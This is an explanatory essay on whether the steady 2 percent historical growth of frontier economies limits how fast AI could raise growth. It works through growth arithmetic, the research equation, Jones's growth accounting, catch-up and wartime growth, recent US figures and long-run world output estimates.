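# Whether historical growth rates limit how fast AI could accelerate economic growth

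## The question, the arithmetic of growth and the three main answers

Economic growth is the year-to-year increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Statisticians measure that quantity as gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country makes for final use in a year, and adjust it for inflation to get real GDP. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP. GDP per person, which is GDP divided by population, is the usual measure of how rich people are on average.

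The United States often stands in for the frontier economy, meaning one that already uses the best available technology, so that its output per person can grow only as that technology improves. US GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). World output grows somewhat faster, at about 3 percent, because it also reflects population growth and catch-up growth, the rapid growth of poorer countries as they adopt technology already used elsewhere. Some people who build AI systems now expect growth of 10, 30 or even 100 percent a year. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the long record of 2 percent growth is a good reason to disbelieve them, partly because people use the same terms to mean different things.

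Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital (machines, buildings, software) do not explain. Economists commonly treat its growth as a measure of technological progress and calculate it by subtraction. Suppose that in a year output grows by 3 percent, the workforce by 1 percent and the capital stock by 3 percent, and that workers receive 70 percent of national income and owners of capital 30 percent. Labour then accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital for 0.9, leaving 1.4 points as growth in total factor productivity. Output per worker rises by 2 percent, more than 1.4, because better technology makes it worth building more capital, which raises output again.

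A remainder is affected by every error in the figures it is calculated from. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) lists the choices that change it: how to value workers' education, how to estimate labour's share of income, whether to count land and natural resources, and how far to trust the GDP figures, which economists dispute in China's case. So a forecaster who appeals to the history of technological progress is relying on something nobody has observed directly. GDP per person is measured more reliably, at least for rich countries in the last century.

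### What a growth rate does to income

A quantity that grows by a fraction g every year doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer (70 / 2 = 35 years). At high rates the shortcut fails: it gives 0.7 years for growth of 100 percent, when the true answer is of course one year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Income after 30 years |
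|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 | 17 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | 2,620 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |

Someone who earns 50,000 dollars today, and whose income grows at the same rate as the economy, would earn about 67,000 dollars after 15 years if that rate were 2 percent a year, or about 2.6 million dollars if it were 30 percent.

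In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then computing the growth rate that implies. "Twice as rich" implies 4.7 percent a year, more than double the frontier's historical pace, and "ten times as rich" implies 16.6 percent. They add that growth would not jump to its new rate overnight, and that a slow start requires faster growth later to reach the same income. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 takes 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise takes nearly 25 percent.

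This exercise is useful and probably lowers most people's guesses, but it is less clear how much it should count as evidence. People judge which income levels are believable in 2041 from their experience of an economy that grows at 2 percent a year, so the exercise partly relies on the historical record again. Very large increases have also happened before. Growth of 2 percent a year for 150 years multiplies income by more than 19, so a tenfold rise in 15 years would be new in its speed rather than its size.

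### Explosive growth and the forecasts in dispute

Davidson, who wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), uses "explosive growth" for growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a stricter definition, which requires world output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its maximum over all previous years. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it rose to 90 the next year, growth that year would be 50 percent, but it would not count as explosive because output would still be below its earlier peak. They also require that statistical agencies measure output, including new products, at least as well as those of rich countries do now. Otherwise, two people could agree on every physical fact about the future and still disagree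 on whether growth had been explosive.

The forecasts that started the recent debate do not all reach this threshold. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, which would double the economy every five to seven years. In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the coming decade could bring growth of 30 percent a year "and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, who collect all three statements, read Douglas as forecasting growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase they quote includes no time period. Annual growth would be 7 percent with one doubling in a decade and 23 percent with three.

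Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the automation of AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects roughly 100 million automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The resulting systems would be much more capable, and would then solve robotics and speed up the other sciences, leading to an "industrial explosion". Nearly all of the economic forecast therefore depends on the last step, in which better AI raises output of every kind.

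Most published estimates by economists are much lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) tabulates fourteen of them, and twelve put AI's addition to annual growth at 2.8 percentage points or less. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 points of total factor productivity a year, or about 0.7 percent over ten years. The highest, from a model built at the research institute Epoch AI, is 30 percent annual growth, which would multiply output almost fourteenfold in ten years. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the Epoch model, see no sign in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that the two camps are converging. Anthropic's economists are more cautious than some of their colleagues. Of their three scenarios for the American economy in 2030, only the one they call extreme has growth of 15 percent, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi.

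### The research equation

If growth per person at the frontier depends on better technology, a forecaster needs some account of where better technology comes from. Most of the literature uses a single equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI in this form:

annual addition to A = S^λ × A^(1−β)

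Here A is the level of technology and S is research effort, the work that goes into finding new ideas. Economists usually measure S by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, so that a pay rise doesn't count as more research. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how results scale with the number of people working at the same time. When λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the results, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how the difficulty of finding ideas changes as technology advances. When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, so each further 1 percent improvement in technology takes more research effort than the last.

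Dividing both sides by A turns the annual addition into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = S^λ / A^β

For technology to grow steadily, the fraction on the right must stay constant, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of S and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S = r × growth of S

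The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. A lasting 1 percent rise in research effort eventually leaves the level of technology r percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

If r = 0.5 (for instance, λ = 1 and β = 2) and research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.5 × 4 = 2 percent a year. This path corrects itself. If technology grew at 3 percent for a while, the bottom of the fraction would grow at 6 percent and the top at only 4, so the growth rate would drift back down to 2. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. In this example, the number of researchers rises by 4 percent a year while productivity per researcher falls at about the same pace, so observed growth stays at a steady 2 percent.

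That smoothness can mislead, because it depends on research effort growing steadily. Suppose effort in the example stays at its current level instead. Technology then improves more and more slowly, and after 25 years its growth rate has halved to 1 percent. Or suppose effort suddenly becomes ten times as large and then continues to grow at 4 percent. Technology growth jumps to 20 percent a year, falls below 10 percent after about three years, is near 5 percent after ten and eventually returns to 2. The level of technology ends up about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) what it would otherwise have been. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the ratio r is still 0.5 and the final gain is the same, but growth peaks at only about 6 percent. So r determines the eventual gain from a jump in research effort, but not how quickly that gain arrives. Forecasting the next decade, rather than the long run, therefore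 requires separate estimates of λ and β, which are harder to estimate than their ratio.

A value of r also means little unless we know how A was measured. In the earlier accounting example, output per worker grew by 2 percent and total factor productivity by 1.4 percent. With research effort growing at 4 percent, r is 0.5 if A is measured by output per worker and 0.35 if it is measured by total factor productivity.

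What would it take for technology to grow at 30 percent a year and keep doing so? With r = 0.5, every rise of A by a factor of 1.3 needs a rise of S by a factor of 1.3 squared, or 1.69. Research effort would have to grow by 69 percent a year, year after year. Human researchers cannot multiply like that. Automated ones perhaps could, for as long as someone keeps building the computers. Nor does technology speed up by itself in this equation. Cunningham and colleagues note that with research effort held fixed, the growth rate rises over time only if the exponent on A exceeds 1, and that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors the estimates lie well below 1. An acceleration has to come from S, which is exactly the input that AI might change. (Output can also grow quickly without much new technology if machines replace workers and people keep building more machines, a separate route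 to high growth.)

### Three things "constrain" can mean

People who claim that historical growth rates constrain the future may mean that growth has a ceiling, a rate the economy cannot exceed. Establishing a ceiling requires a mechanism, because the highest growth rate on record doesn't show that faster growth is impossible, just as the fastest mile run by 1950 didn't show that nobody could run faster. Some machines do have such limits. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, points out that electric motors already have an energy efficiency of around 90 percent, so no motor will ever be ten times as efficient. Nobody has shown a comparable limit on the growth of total output at 5 or 10 percent a year. Moll and Imas, who doubt the high forecasts, stress that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. They say an ordinary textbook model will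 produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour.

A more modest argument starts the forecast from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. *The limits to explosive growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argues, roughly, that keeping a frontier economy growing at 3 percent is already extremely hard, so much higher rates should seem less plausible. This is reasonable, but the base rate depends on which cases are treated as comparable. Under a crude rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, something that has failed to happen in n years has a chance of m/(n + m + 1) of happening at least once in the next m. World output has never grown by 30 percent in a year. Counting the roughly 125 years since 1900, the rule gives a 7 percent chance of such a year in the coming decade; counting 10,000 years, it gives 0.1 percent.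 Neither number deserves much trust, because growth in one year resembles growth in the next, so the years are not independent trials. The longer record also shows growth speeding up. On the rough estimates that Davidson uses, world growth rose from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year and then to 3 percent. A forecaster who counts these changes in the growth rate, rather than the years without 30 percent growth, can take the same 10,000 years as a reason to expect a further rise.

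The historical growth rate may instead depend on inputs that AI would change. In the research equation, technology grew at 2 percent because research effort grew at 4 percent, and effort grew no faster because the supply of people to train and employ was limited. On this reading, the 2 percent rate constrains future growth only while the inputs behave as they did. Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise that an economy can get more machines by investing more of its output, but cannot get more human labour that way. If AI systems can do the work of people, investment can expand the supply of labour too, and the shortage that limited past growth would no longer apply.

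The evidence needed to settle the matter depends on which of these claims is at issue. Another fifty years of 2 percent growth without labour-replacing AI would strengthen the base-rate argument but would not affect the by-product argument. Evidence that a shortage of some input other than labour had always limited growth would seriously weaken the by-product argument, because replacing workers would not relieve that shortage.

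### Three main answers

One answer, held by Vinding, is that the historical record and recent signs of slowing are together strong evidence against a growth explosion. He cites economists' projections, slower innovation and the approaching end of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). He concludes only that an explosion is not the most likely outcome.

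Others reply that scarce human labour limited past growth, and that this limit would not apply to an economy in which AI does the work. Davidson, who gives the fullest statement of this view, finds explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a bolder claim, calculating from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

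Moll and Imas accept the theory of explosive growth but think it very unlikely that all its assumptions will hold in the next 10 to 15 years. Those assumptions, which must hold together, include fast automation across the whole economy. They call 4 to 5 percent growth a much more reasonable baseline for that period, though they say it is not a forecast. They have also bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

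These answers conflict less than their tone suggests. Davidson writes about any year up to 2100, while Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. A reader could consistently give explosive growth a 30 percent chance this century, agree with Vinding that it is not the likeliest outcome, and take the Moll and Imas side of the bet. The answers do disagree about why growth has been so steady. If scarce labour kept it at 2 percent, the historical record is little guide to an economy with abundant artificial workers. But if many separate bottlenecks held growth back, most of them will remain even when such workers are abundant.

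## What the growth of mature economies shows

The case for expecting slow growth usually begins with a chart of American GDP per person since about 1870. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a constant growth rate appears as a straight line, and a line that rises by 2 percent a year fits the data remarkably well. Charles Jones, who introduced the research equation, reproduces the chart in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), a paper for central bankers, and remarks that projecting the line forward has worked very well as a forecast. Growth was above 2 percent in some decades and below it in others. The Great Depression cut American output by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and the Second World War then lifted it far above trend, but by the 1950s income per person was again close to the old line.

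The early part of the series is weaker evidence. Official American accounts start in 1929, so for earlier years Jones relies on estimates that the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa compiled much later. The United States was also behind the frontier in 1870, when Britain still had higher output per person, so some American growth before 1900 was catch-up growth.

Over the same 150 years, Americans acquired electric light and electric motors, cars, tractors, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Jones says that electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor did not accelerate growth, and neither did the others. A lasting change in the growth rate would have been easy to see. An extra half a percentage point a year from the start would have made Americans twice as rich as they are, and the same increase for only thirty years would have left income 16 percent above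 the trend line. People who lived through electrification had good reason to think it would transform the economy, and it did, but the growth rate did not change. Anyone who expects AI to raise growth to 10 percent has to explain why it differs from all of these technologies.

The slowdown in growth in recent decades strengthens the argument. Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.1 percent a year between 1990 and 2003, but by only 0.6 percent a year between 2003 and 2022. In manufacturing, annual growth fell from 1.6 percent to 0.4 percent, with almost no growth after 2005. Broadband, smartphones and cloud computing spread during this period of slower growth.

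This record is a small sample, though. It covers one country and perhaps half a dozen major technologies, whose effects overlapped because each took decades to spread. The historian Paul David called the electrification of factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" (quoted in Rinehart's 2026 testimony to the US Senate). Slow adoption spreads a technology's effect over a long period, during which the effects of older technologies fade. Jones himself suggests that the arrival of a new general-purpose technology every few decades may have kept growth at 2 percent. If so, growth would have declined without electricity and computers, and AI might simply be the next such technology. Davidson accepts the steady record as the better guide to the near future, since its data are recent and good, but doesn't think 120 years of steady growth can rule out a later rise.

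### Jones's growth accounting

The main reply to the argument from steadiness is that the growth rate held still only because several of its causes kept increasing. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts numbers on this for the United States since the 1950s. He writes GDP per person as a product:

y = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × A × M × h × ℓ × (1 − s)

Here K/Y is the capital stock relative to output, α is capital's share of income, and A is the stock of ideas. M measures how well the economy matches people and capital to the work they do best. h is the skill workers gain from schooling, ℓ is the share of the population with a job, and s is the share of workers who do research. The growth rate of a product is very nearly the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so Jones can divide the 2 percent into parts. The factor 1 − s adds almost nothing, because researchers are such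 a small share of the workforce that it stays close to 1.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Just under one extra year per decade, each raising output per worker by about 6 percent |
| More people in work | 0.2 | A rise from about 55 to 62 percent of the population since 1950, as women entered paid work |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | Estimated gains from less discrimination |
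| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | One third of that share's assumed growth of 2 percent |
| Larger population | 0.3 | One third of labour force growth of 1 percent |
| More capital relative to output | 0 | The ratio has been steady |
| Total | 2.0 | |

The table includes the use of talent because barriers used to keep many able people out of the jobs they would have done best. Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the US Supreme Court, finished third in her law school class in 1952, and the only job she could get in the private sector was as a legal secretary. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. The 0.3 points come from a study of this change, but other research finds that manufacturing industries became worse at allocating capital and labour over time, so Jones treats the figure as a rough guess.

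Subtracting schooling, employment and the use of talent from 2.0 leaves 1.0 point for new ideas. To split that point, Jones uses the long-run result of the research equation, in which technology grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. He assumes that r is one third. Research effort must then have grown by 3 percent a year, of which the labour force supplied 1 percent and the rising share of workers in research the other 2. (His measure of technology takes credit for the extra capital that new ideas make worth building, so it grows faster than total factor productivity as statistical agencies report it.)

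Jones assumes this last split. He acknowledges that he has one number to explain and two unknowns, and calls the exercise "back-of-the-envelope". If r were one half, research effort would have needed to grow by only 2 percent a year, and population and the research share would have added 0.5 points each. An earlier version of the exercise, in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014), started from a measure of research effort instead. It compared growth of 4.2 percent a year in research effort with growth of 1.61 percent in ideas, which gives an r of 0.38. The two estimates of r are close, though both depend on how much of the research done in Germany, Japan or China one counts, and on whether starting a new firm counts as research.

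### Why the accounting implies slower growth without AI

Most of the items in the table cannot rise forever. The human lifespan limits years of schooling, and the shares of people in work and of workers in research cannot exceed 100 percent. The use of talent can improve only until everyone is in the right job. When any of these stops rising, the income gained from it remains, but it no longer adds to growth. Only population can grow indefinitely, and it supplied 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of growth. Jones therefore concludes that American growth has been far above its long-run rate for more than half a century.

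Some of the inputs have already begun to level off. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but graduation rates have been flat since the 1990s. Gains in schooling slowed markedly among Americans born after 1950 and stopped in the most recent generations that Fernald and Jones examined. Growth in American research employment slowed from 3.2 percent a year between 1981 and 2002 to 2.1 percent over the next twelve years, and Japan's slowed from 3.3 percent to 0.5. Investment in research, software and entertainment rose from about 1 percent of American GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent, an increase that cannot be repeated indefinitely.

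If schooling, employment and the use of talent stopped improving tomorrow, growth would drop at once from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the remaining growth would all come from new ideas. If the research share also stopped rising, the contribution of ideas would slowly decline towards 0.3 percent. In Jones's formula, the speed of that decline depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With β at 3, his figure for the whole economy, technology growth would take about 29 years to fall halfway to 0.3 percent, reaching roughly 0.7 percent. The long-run rate is therefore a poor forecast for 2040, even if every number in the table is right.

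It could also be too high, because it assumes that the labour force keeps growing by 1 percent a year. Women in rich countries now have 1.7 children on average, too few to keep a population from shrinking in the long run. Jones argues that growth in living standards would end if the number of researchers eventually fell. But he also points out that China and India, each with as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, are joining world research, and that many talented people still don't become researchers. Women accounted for 4 percent of American inventors in 1976 and still only 12 percent in 2020. These additional researchers could postpone the slowdown for decades, though the supply of them will eventually run out.

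If the accounting is roughly right, the 2 percent growth rate resulted from schooling, employment and research effort all rising together, and it would have been lower had they risen more slowly. That greatly weakens the case for treating the rate as a law of growth, because a law would hold whatever the inputs did. It also means 2 percent is not the natural forecast for a world without AI. Some of AI's contribution may go into replacing sources of growth that are running out, in which case growth would continue at the same steady rate even though AI had contributed a great deal.

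However, the accounting shows which inputs rose without explaining why their contributions added up to about 2 percent for so long. The table starts in the 1950s, while the line starts around 1870, when few people finished secondary school and hardly any firm had a research laboratory. The self-correction in the research equation partly explains the steadiness, but it steadies only growth that comes from ideas, and only if research effort itself grows smoothly. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that some other force keeps frontier growth near 2 percent. Until somebody identifies such a force, forecasts should probably still give the long steadiness some weight beyond what the table explains.

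The table doesn't make explosive growth look easy either. With r at one third, research effort would have to more than double every year to keep technology growing at 30 percent. Even 5 percent growth would require effort to rise by 16 percent a year, about five times the pace that Jones infers for the past. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but expects weak links, the tasks that remain hard to automate, to slow the acceleration. Past automation is some guide to how much these tasks might slow it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that the main benefit of past automation came from giving a growing set of tasks to fast-improving machines.

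### Catch-up growth and the war economy

Some countries have grown much faster than 2 percent a year for decades. Japan's GDP grew 9 to 10 percent a year from the mid-1950s until the oil crisis of 1973. South Korea averaged about 8 or 9 percent from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s. China reported about 10 percent a year for the three decades after 1980, although many economists think the official figures are somewhat too high.

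So the need to build factories, roads and power stations, and to train people to use them, does not limit a large economy to growth of 2 or 3 percent a year. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people moved from farms to cities within a generation, and firms, banks, schools and local governments coped with an economy that changed every few years. These cases are evidence against the claim that institutions or habits could never keep up with growth of 8 or 10 percent.

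They do not show how fast the frontier can move, though. Japanese firms in 1955 could license, buy or copy machines and methods that American firms had spent decades developing. The research equation does not describe such an economy, because its technology can improve without domestic research. Jones makes the same point with Luxembourg and Singapore, whose prosperity clearly does not come from the ideas of their own researchers. Catch-up growth also slows as the gap closes. Japan came close to the frontier, and since the early 1990s it has grown by only about 1 percent a year.

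The same cases also give reason to doubt forecasts of 30 percent growth. Poor countries could draw on a huge stock of proven technology, so a shortage of ideas did not limit them, yet no large country sustained growth much above 10 percent. Part of the reason is that investment limits how fast capital can grow. The capital stock's growth rate is investment as a share of existing capital, minus the share that wears out. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year. An economy that invests 40 percent of its output, a very high share that China exceeded for years, then adds 13 percent to its capital and loses 5 percent, for net growth of 8 percent. To expand its capital by 30 percent a year, it would have to invest 105 percent of its output.

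AI could change this result if machines produced far more each year relative to what they cost. If capital were worth only one year of output, investing 35 percent of output would be enough for 30 percent growth. Explosive growth would therefore require more than many new ideas and artificial workers. Either existing capital would have to produce much more, or new capital would have to produce output equal to its value much sooner than today's mix of houses, offices, roads and machines does.

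The United States came closer to the explosive threshold than any of these countries when it armed for the Second World War. Real GDP rose by about 18 percent in 1941, 19 percent in 1942 and 17 percent in 1943, or 64 percent in three years. GDP had already passed its 1929 level by 1940, so this was more than a recovery of lost output. But the economy still had a lot of idle labour to draw on, with about one worker in seven unemployed in 1940 and almost none by 1943. Millions of women took jobs, factories ran extra shifts, and car makers switched from civilian cars to tanks and aircraft engines.

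The war years show how quickly an industrial economy can shift production when one buyer will pay for almost anything and political resistance is weak. They provide little evidence of how fast an economy can keep growing, since a country can put its unemployed to work only once. GDP grew by about 8 percent in 1944 and fell in each of the next two years. The wartime figures are also unusually hard to interpret, because the government negotiated the prices it paid for weapons and held down the prices of civilian goods that were often unavailable.

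### The figures for 2025 and 2026

American growth was strong in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated it at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), then raised the figure to 4.3 percent on 25 November. An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Over the three months from July to September, output rose by 1.1 percent. National income, which the bureau calculates from separate data on wages and profits, grew at a similar annual rate of 4.4 percent, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The bureau plans a third estimate for 23 December.

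A single quarter is poor evidence of a change in trend. U.S. growth was 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.2 percent in the fourth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), then about 2.5 and 2.2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026. Growth over those four quarters was 2.3 percent, and somewhat less per person. The estimates also change considerably after they are first published. The bureau first reported 1.5 percent for the second quarter of 2026 and later 2.2 percent (Financial Express, 2026, *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*).

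Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, bears more directly on technology than GDP does because it excludes growth that comes only from more hours of work. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports preliminary official figures showing that productivity in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, as output rose by 3.7 percent and hours by 0.1 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) puts growth over the full year at 2.1 percent. These figures predate the upward revision of GDP and will probably rise too. The gap between the quarterly rate and growth over the full year was even wider a year earlier. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports an annual rate of 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025 and growth of 1.9 percent over the year.

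The best sign of faster growth is that productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. If that difference lasted, it would matter a great deal for living standards. But growth in the earlier period, which included the financial crisis and a slow recovery, was weak by historical standards, and 2.2 percent is close to the American average since the 1940s. The newer period also began three years before ChatGPT appeared and includes the pandemic. Some of the improvement comes from revisions to the data. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate for the current cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, partly because it had lowered its count of hours worked without changing its estimate of output.

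### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP through investment and through productivity, with different implications for future growth. When a company builds a data centre, the construction, equipment and software count as investment immediately, even if no one ever finds a good use for the computing power. When a law firm or a hospital uses AI to do more work with the same staff, the gain appears as higher productivity. Only the productivity gain suggests that the use of AI is making the economy's technology improve faster.

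A building boom also adds to growth only while it keeps expanding. Suppose spending on data centres rises from 1 to 2 percent of GDP within a year, and all the equipment is American. That adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. If spending then stays at 2 percent, it adds nothing to the next year's growth, although GDP remains higher. In practice the initial boost is smaller, because many of the chips are imported and imports don't count towards GDP.

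Building clearly contributed to growth in the third quarter of 2026. Brown attributes part of the upward revision to AI construction and software investment. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics expects growth to rely increasingly on a boom in capital spending, caused partly by AI. Consumer spending was important too, adding about 2.5 percentage points to growth in the second quarter, compared with about 0.8 from all investment.

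Labour productivity does not cleanly separate the effect of building data centres from the effect of using AI. Data centres take relatively few hours of work for each dollar spent, so a building boom can raise output per hour across the economy before AI makes anyone more efficient. Better evidence would come from several years of productivity data on industries that use AI heavily but do not produce it, adjusted for the extra capital they employ. Workers' share of business output offers another hint, since it would fall if machines replaced people on a large scale. It fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, but higher profit margins could have the same effect.

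### What GDP misses

GDP is a sum of market values, so things people get for free add little or nothing to it, however useful they are. If a free chatbot replaced a paid tutor, measured output could fall while the student learned just as much. Some economists have used this to explain the productivity slowdown, arguing that much of what search engines and social media provide is missing from the statistics. Jones replies that the slowdown was more severe in manufacturing, where output is easier to measure. This is good evidence that the slowdown is real, but we can't use it to estimate the value of the free services, because factories don't make them.

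Statisticians also have to separate changes in spending into changes in price and changes in quantity. If companies spend 10 percent more on software at an unchanged price, they get 10 percent more software, but if the price has fallen by 10 percent, they get about 22 percent more. The upward revision to investment in the third quarter of 2026 came mainly from a new estimate of software prices, according to The Rio Times. So a sizeable part of the apparent AI boom depends on a judgement about software prices.

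Price indexes also have trouble with entirely new products, because they compare what the same good costs at two dates, and some goods, such as antibiotics in 1900, weren't available at the earlier date. The official record therefore probably understates how much life improved in some periods, perhaps by more in some than in others. This weakens the claim that no technology ever shifted the growth rate, since the chart shows only that none shifted the measured rate.

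Fast technical progress can also have little effect on GDP because people spend so little on what has improved. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of transistors: the owner of a desktop computer has 100 million times as many as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. If a product makes up 1 percent of spending, doubling its output in a year adds about one point to GDP growth, and less if its price falls so quickly that its share of spending shrinks. AI could likewise improve very rapidly for years while the economy grew by 3 percent a year.

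Measurement errors of this kind could easily hide an extra half a percentage point of annual growth, which is as much as many economists expect AI to add, but they could not hide explosive growth for long. If output grew by 30 percent a year for ten years and statisticians reported 2 percent throughout, by the end they would be missing more than nine tenths of output.

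## What world output over thousands of years shows

The straight line in American income covers about 150 years, little more than 1 percent of the time since people began to farm. Over that longer period, growth sped up greatly. De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) puts the growth of world output at about 0.04 percent a year in the ten thousand years before the year 1, 1.2 percent in the nineteenth century and 3 percent in the twentieth. Several researchers have fitted curves to this history, and some of the curves reach infinity within the lifetime of people now alive, including one that does so on 13 November 2026.

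### Where the figures before 1800 come from

No one measured the world's population or output before modern times. Historians estimate population from ancient censuses where any survive. Elsewhere, and for the whole Stone Age, they multiply the inhabited area by the number of people per square kilometre that a given way of life could feed. For 300,000 BC, Edward Deevey assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, which gives about one million people, and many later series still use his 1960 figures. For the period between one million and 500,000 BC, a 1984 estimate put the population at half a million. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, repeated the 1984 calculation with the same assumptions and got 9.65 million.

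Where the published population series overlap, they seldom differ by more than 30 percent. This agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy, because later authors mostly copied or adjusted earlier estimates. De Long warns that the agreement doesn't mean the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same". One database, built for climate research, puts the possible error at 1 percent for the year 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

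Incomes are even harder to estimate. The economic historian Angus Maddison put world income per person at 467 dollars (in 1990 prices) for the year 1, 453 for the year 1000 and 566 for 1500. Other researchers use population to guess incomes between those dates and before the year 1. De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, one extra percentage point of population growth went with 1,165 dollars more income per person, and applied this relationship backwards for a million years. Roodman keeps Maddison's estimates, assumes a subsistence income of 400 dollars in 10,000 BC and earlier, and lets income rise and fall with population in between. This produces some odd results. In his series, world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 because population fell, although historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

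So the output series before 1500 is largely the population series over again, and a curve that fits both has not passed two independent tests. De Long's preferred series has a further problem. He multiplies growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, to allow for goods that did not exist then, and admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800 and nothing before, which builds in some of the acceleration. Roodman leaves it out, since goods also improved between 800 and 1800. (The De Long figures in this section leave it out too.)

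Even so, ancient growth was undoubtedly slow. If the true population in 10,000 BC was twice the accepted figure, average annual growth over the next ten thousand years would be only 0.007 percentage points lower. The errors matter much more for determining in which centuries growth sped up and whether it did so smoothly.

### Hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth, an economy grows at the same rate whatever its size. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises with the level of output y, as some power B of it:

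growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and if B is 0.5 it must become four times as large to grow twice as fast. Multiplying by y turns the growth rate into the yearly addition to output:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

To solve this, divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate from today's level y₀, which gives

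y = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

The quantity in brackets shrinks by the same amount every year. When it reaches zero, y is infinite. Since today's growth rate g₀ equals s × y₀^B, the number of years until then is

t* = y₀^(−B) / (s × B) = 1 / (B × g₀)

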